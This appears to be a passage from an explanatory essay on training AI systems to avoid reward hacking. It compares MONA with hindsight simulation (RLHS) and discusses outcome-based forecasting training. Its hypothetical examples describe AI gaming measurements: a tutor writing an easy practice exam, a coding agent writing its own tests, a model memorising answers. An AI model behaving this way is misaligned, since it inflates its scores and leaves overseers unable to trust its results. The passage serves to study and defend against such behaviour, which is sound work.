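A human overseer can't rate millions of actions, so a model would have to learn to imitate her ratings. Heath tested this in the camera environment with two classifiers. One predicted whether an action was part of the intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it was part of a hack, and the approval reward was the difference between their predictions.

The best version never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to hack it. The training was also short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were tried only once. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment whether learned approval is safe.

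A deeper problem with the design is that someone has to label examples of hacking to train the second classifier, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognise hacking.

### Where the two methods conflict

RLHS helps when an action looks good but has bad consequences, while MONA helps when an agent does something bad to produce measured consequences that look good.

The false reassurance is the first kind of mistake. For the second kind, suppose the tutor also writes a practice exam at the end of term, and the teacher judges the tutor by the results. If the practice exam is thorough, 60% of students pass both it and the real exam. If it is easy, 90% pass it, but students study less and only 50% pass the real exam.

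| | Forecast | Simulated result | True exam pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False reassurance | 80% | 44% | 44% |
| Thorough practice exam | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Easy practice exam | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The forecasts in the first two rows come from the misled student. In the last two rows, they come from a sensible teacher, and the simulated results are practice-exam results. Rating the forecast picks the wrong message and the right practice exam, while rating the simulated result does the opposite. A more accurate simulator wouldn't help with the practice exam, because the wrong one really would produce good results.

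Farquhar and colleagues apply this objection to RLHS. They describe RLHS as a remedy for a single-step hack (telling users what they want to hear) but argue that its hindsight feedback brings back multi-step hacks. They would keep the overseer's forecast and use other methods to help her judge each step. Their experiment is only indirect evidence against RLHS, because it turned the simulated result straight into a score. RLHS shows the result to an evaluator, who might notice that the practice exam was too easy. Lindner similarly told Filan that someone who watches a simulation of herself being manipulated may be more suspicious than someone who has already been manipulated.

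The shopping experiments give little evidence either way. The chatbot gave advice, the customer made one decision, and the outcome was whether a product had a feature. The chatbot could not change the product or how anyone checked it. In that case, rating the advice in hindsight is clearly better than rating it by a forecast that the chatbot has influenced. The conflict becomes serious when the system keeps acting after the first rating and can affect the measurements used for later ratings.

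The choice therefore depends on whether the system could improve the simulated outcome without improving the real one. RLHS seems the better choice for shopping advice, where the system mostly can't do this. A coding agent that writes its own tests can, so the overseer should judge each step without seeing the scores that step will produce. A simulation of the real exam would remove the conflict in the table, but there are often too few real results to build one.

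### Training on events that have already happened

Forecasting is one area where real outcomes are plentiful. A model can be asked whether a law will pass by June, and in July everyone knows the answer. The usual reward is the negative of the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

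$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The expected score is lowest when $p = q$, so honest forecasts get the highest reward on average. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.29 for a forecast of 99%.

Single outcomes are noisy, though. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 99% scores better than a forecast of 70% every time it happens. This matters if the developer uses GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. If one attempt forecasts 70% and another 99%, the higher-scoring forecast gets +1 after the division and the other gets −1, however much their scores differ. The overconfident forecast then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, because its large losses no longer count for more than its small but more frequent gains. *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that several forecasting projects have experimented with removing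 this division.

#### Avoiding the wait

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking the model about past events and giving it only information from before they happened. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, with questions from a prediction market and news headlines. Their small model, with 14 billion parameters, made forecasts at least as accurate as those of o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and its probabilities were much better calibrated. In a trading simulation, its bets returned over 10%, though real bets might have done worse because large ones move the price. Three of the five researchers worked for a company, Lightning Rod Labs.

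*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 5 to 10% improvement in the Brier score from this and a related project. It also warns that models may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. One would expect this from a model that had begun to memorise the training questions, since certainty is the best forecast when the answer is known. Stopping training earlier is one remedy.

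*Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains on events after they resolve and reports substantial gains in calibration and accuracy over the original models. *AlphaBet* extends the idea from single forecasts to agents that research a question on several dates. It uses the eventual outcome to reward each forecast, just as the one exam result has to be used to reward ten weekly decisions.

#### When the answer leaks

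When a model forecasts past events, it may already have access to the answers. A model whose training text runs to December can remember what happened in June. A search tool may return an article that an editor has updated without changing its original date. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a program writes questions from news reports, it will produce questions about a minister's resignation mainly when a minister has resigned, so the model can learn to answer yes.

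Each leak rewards the model for something other than forecasting, and a test set built the same way would hide the problem. Developers can freeze the collection of articles, use only events that happened after the model's training text was written, and write questions before the answers are known. The surest check is to test the model on events that haven't happened yet.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on such events. The system stores each forecast and the steps that led to it, then adds the reward and updates the model when the event resolves. It reports that the forecasts of three openly available models improved over time with this training. The models can't have memorized the answers, but their rewards are again delayed. Questions that resolve within days will supply most of the early rewards, so a model may learn little about events that take a year.

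#### From forecasts to advice

Real outcomes work well for rewarding forecasts because a forecaster usually can't influence the event. Predicting that a law will pass doesn't help it pass, so the forecaster can increase its reward only by forecasting better. But a system that gives advice can influence the outcome it is rewarded for. A tutor rewarded for real practice-exam results, for example, could raise them by writing an easier exam.

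A forecaster trained on resolved events might still make a better simulator for RLHS, or a better adviser to an overseer. A developer would first have to check that it can predict the effects of an action, since even an accurate forecaster can get these wrong when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. For example, if mainly weak students attend revision classes, a simulator trained on school records could associate attendance with low marks and reward the tutor for telling students to stay at home.
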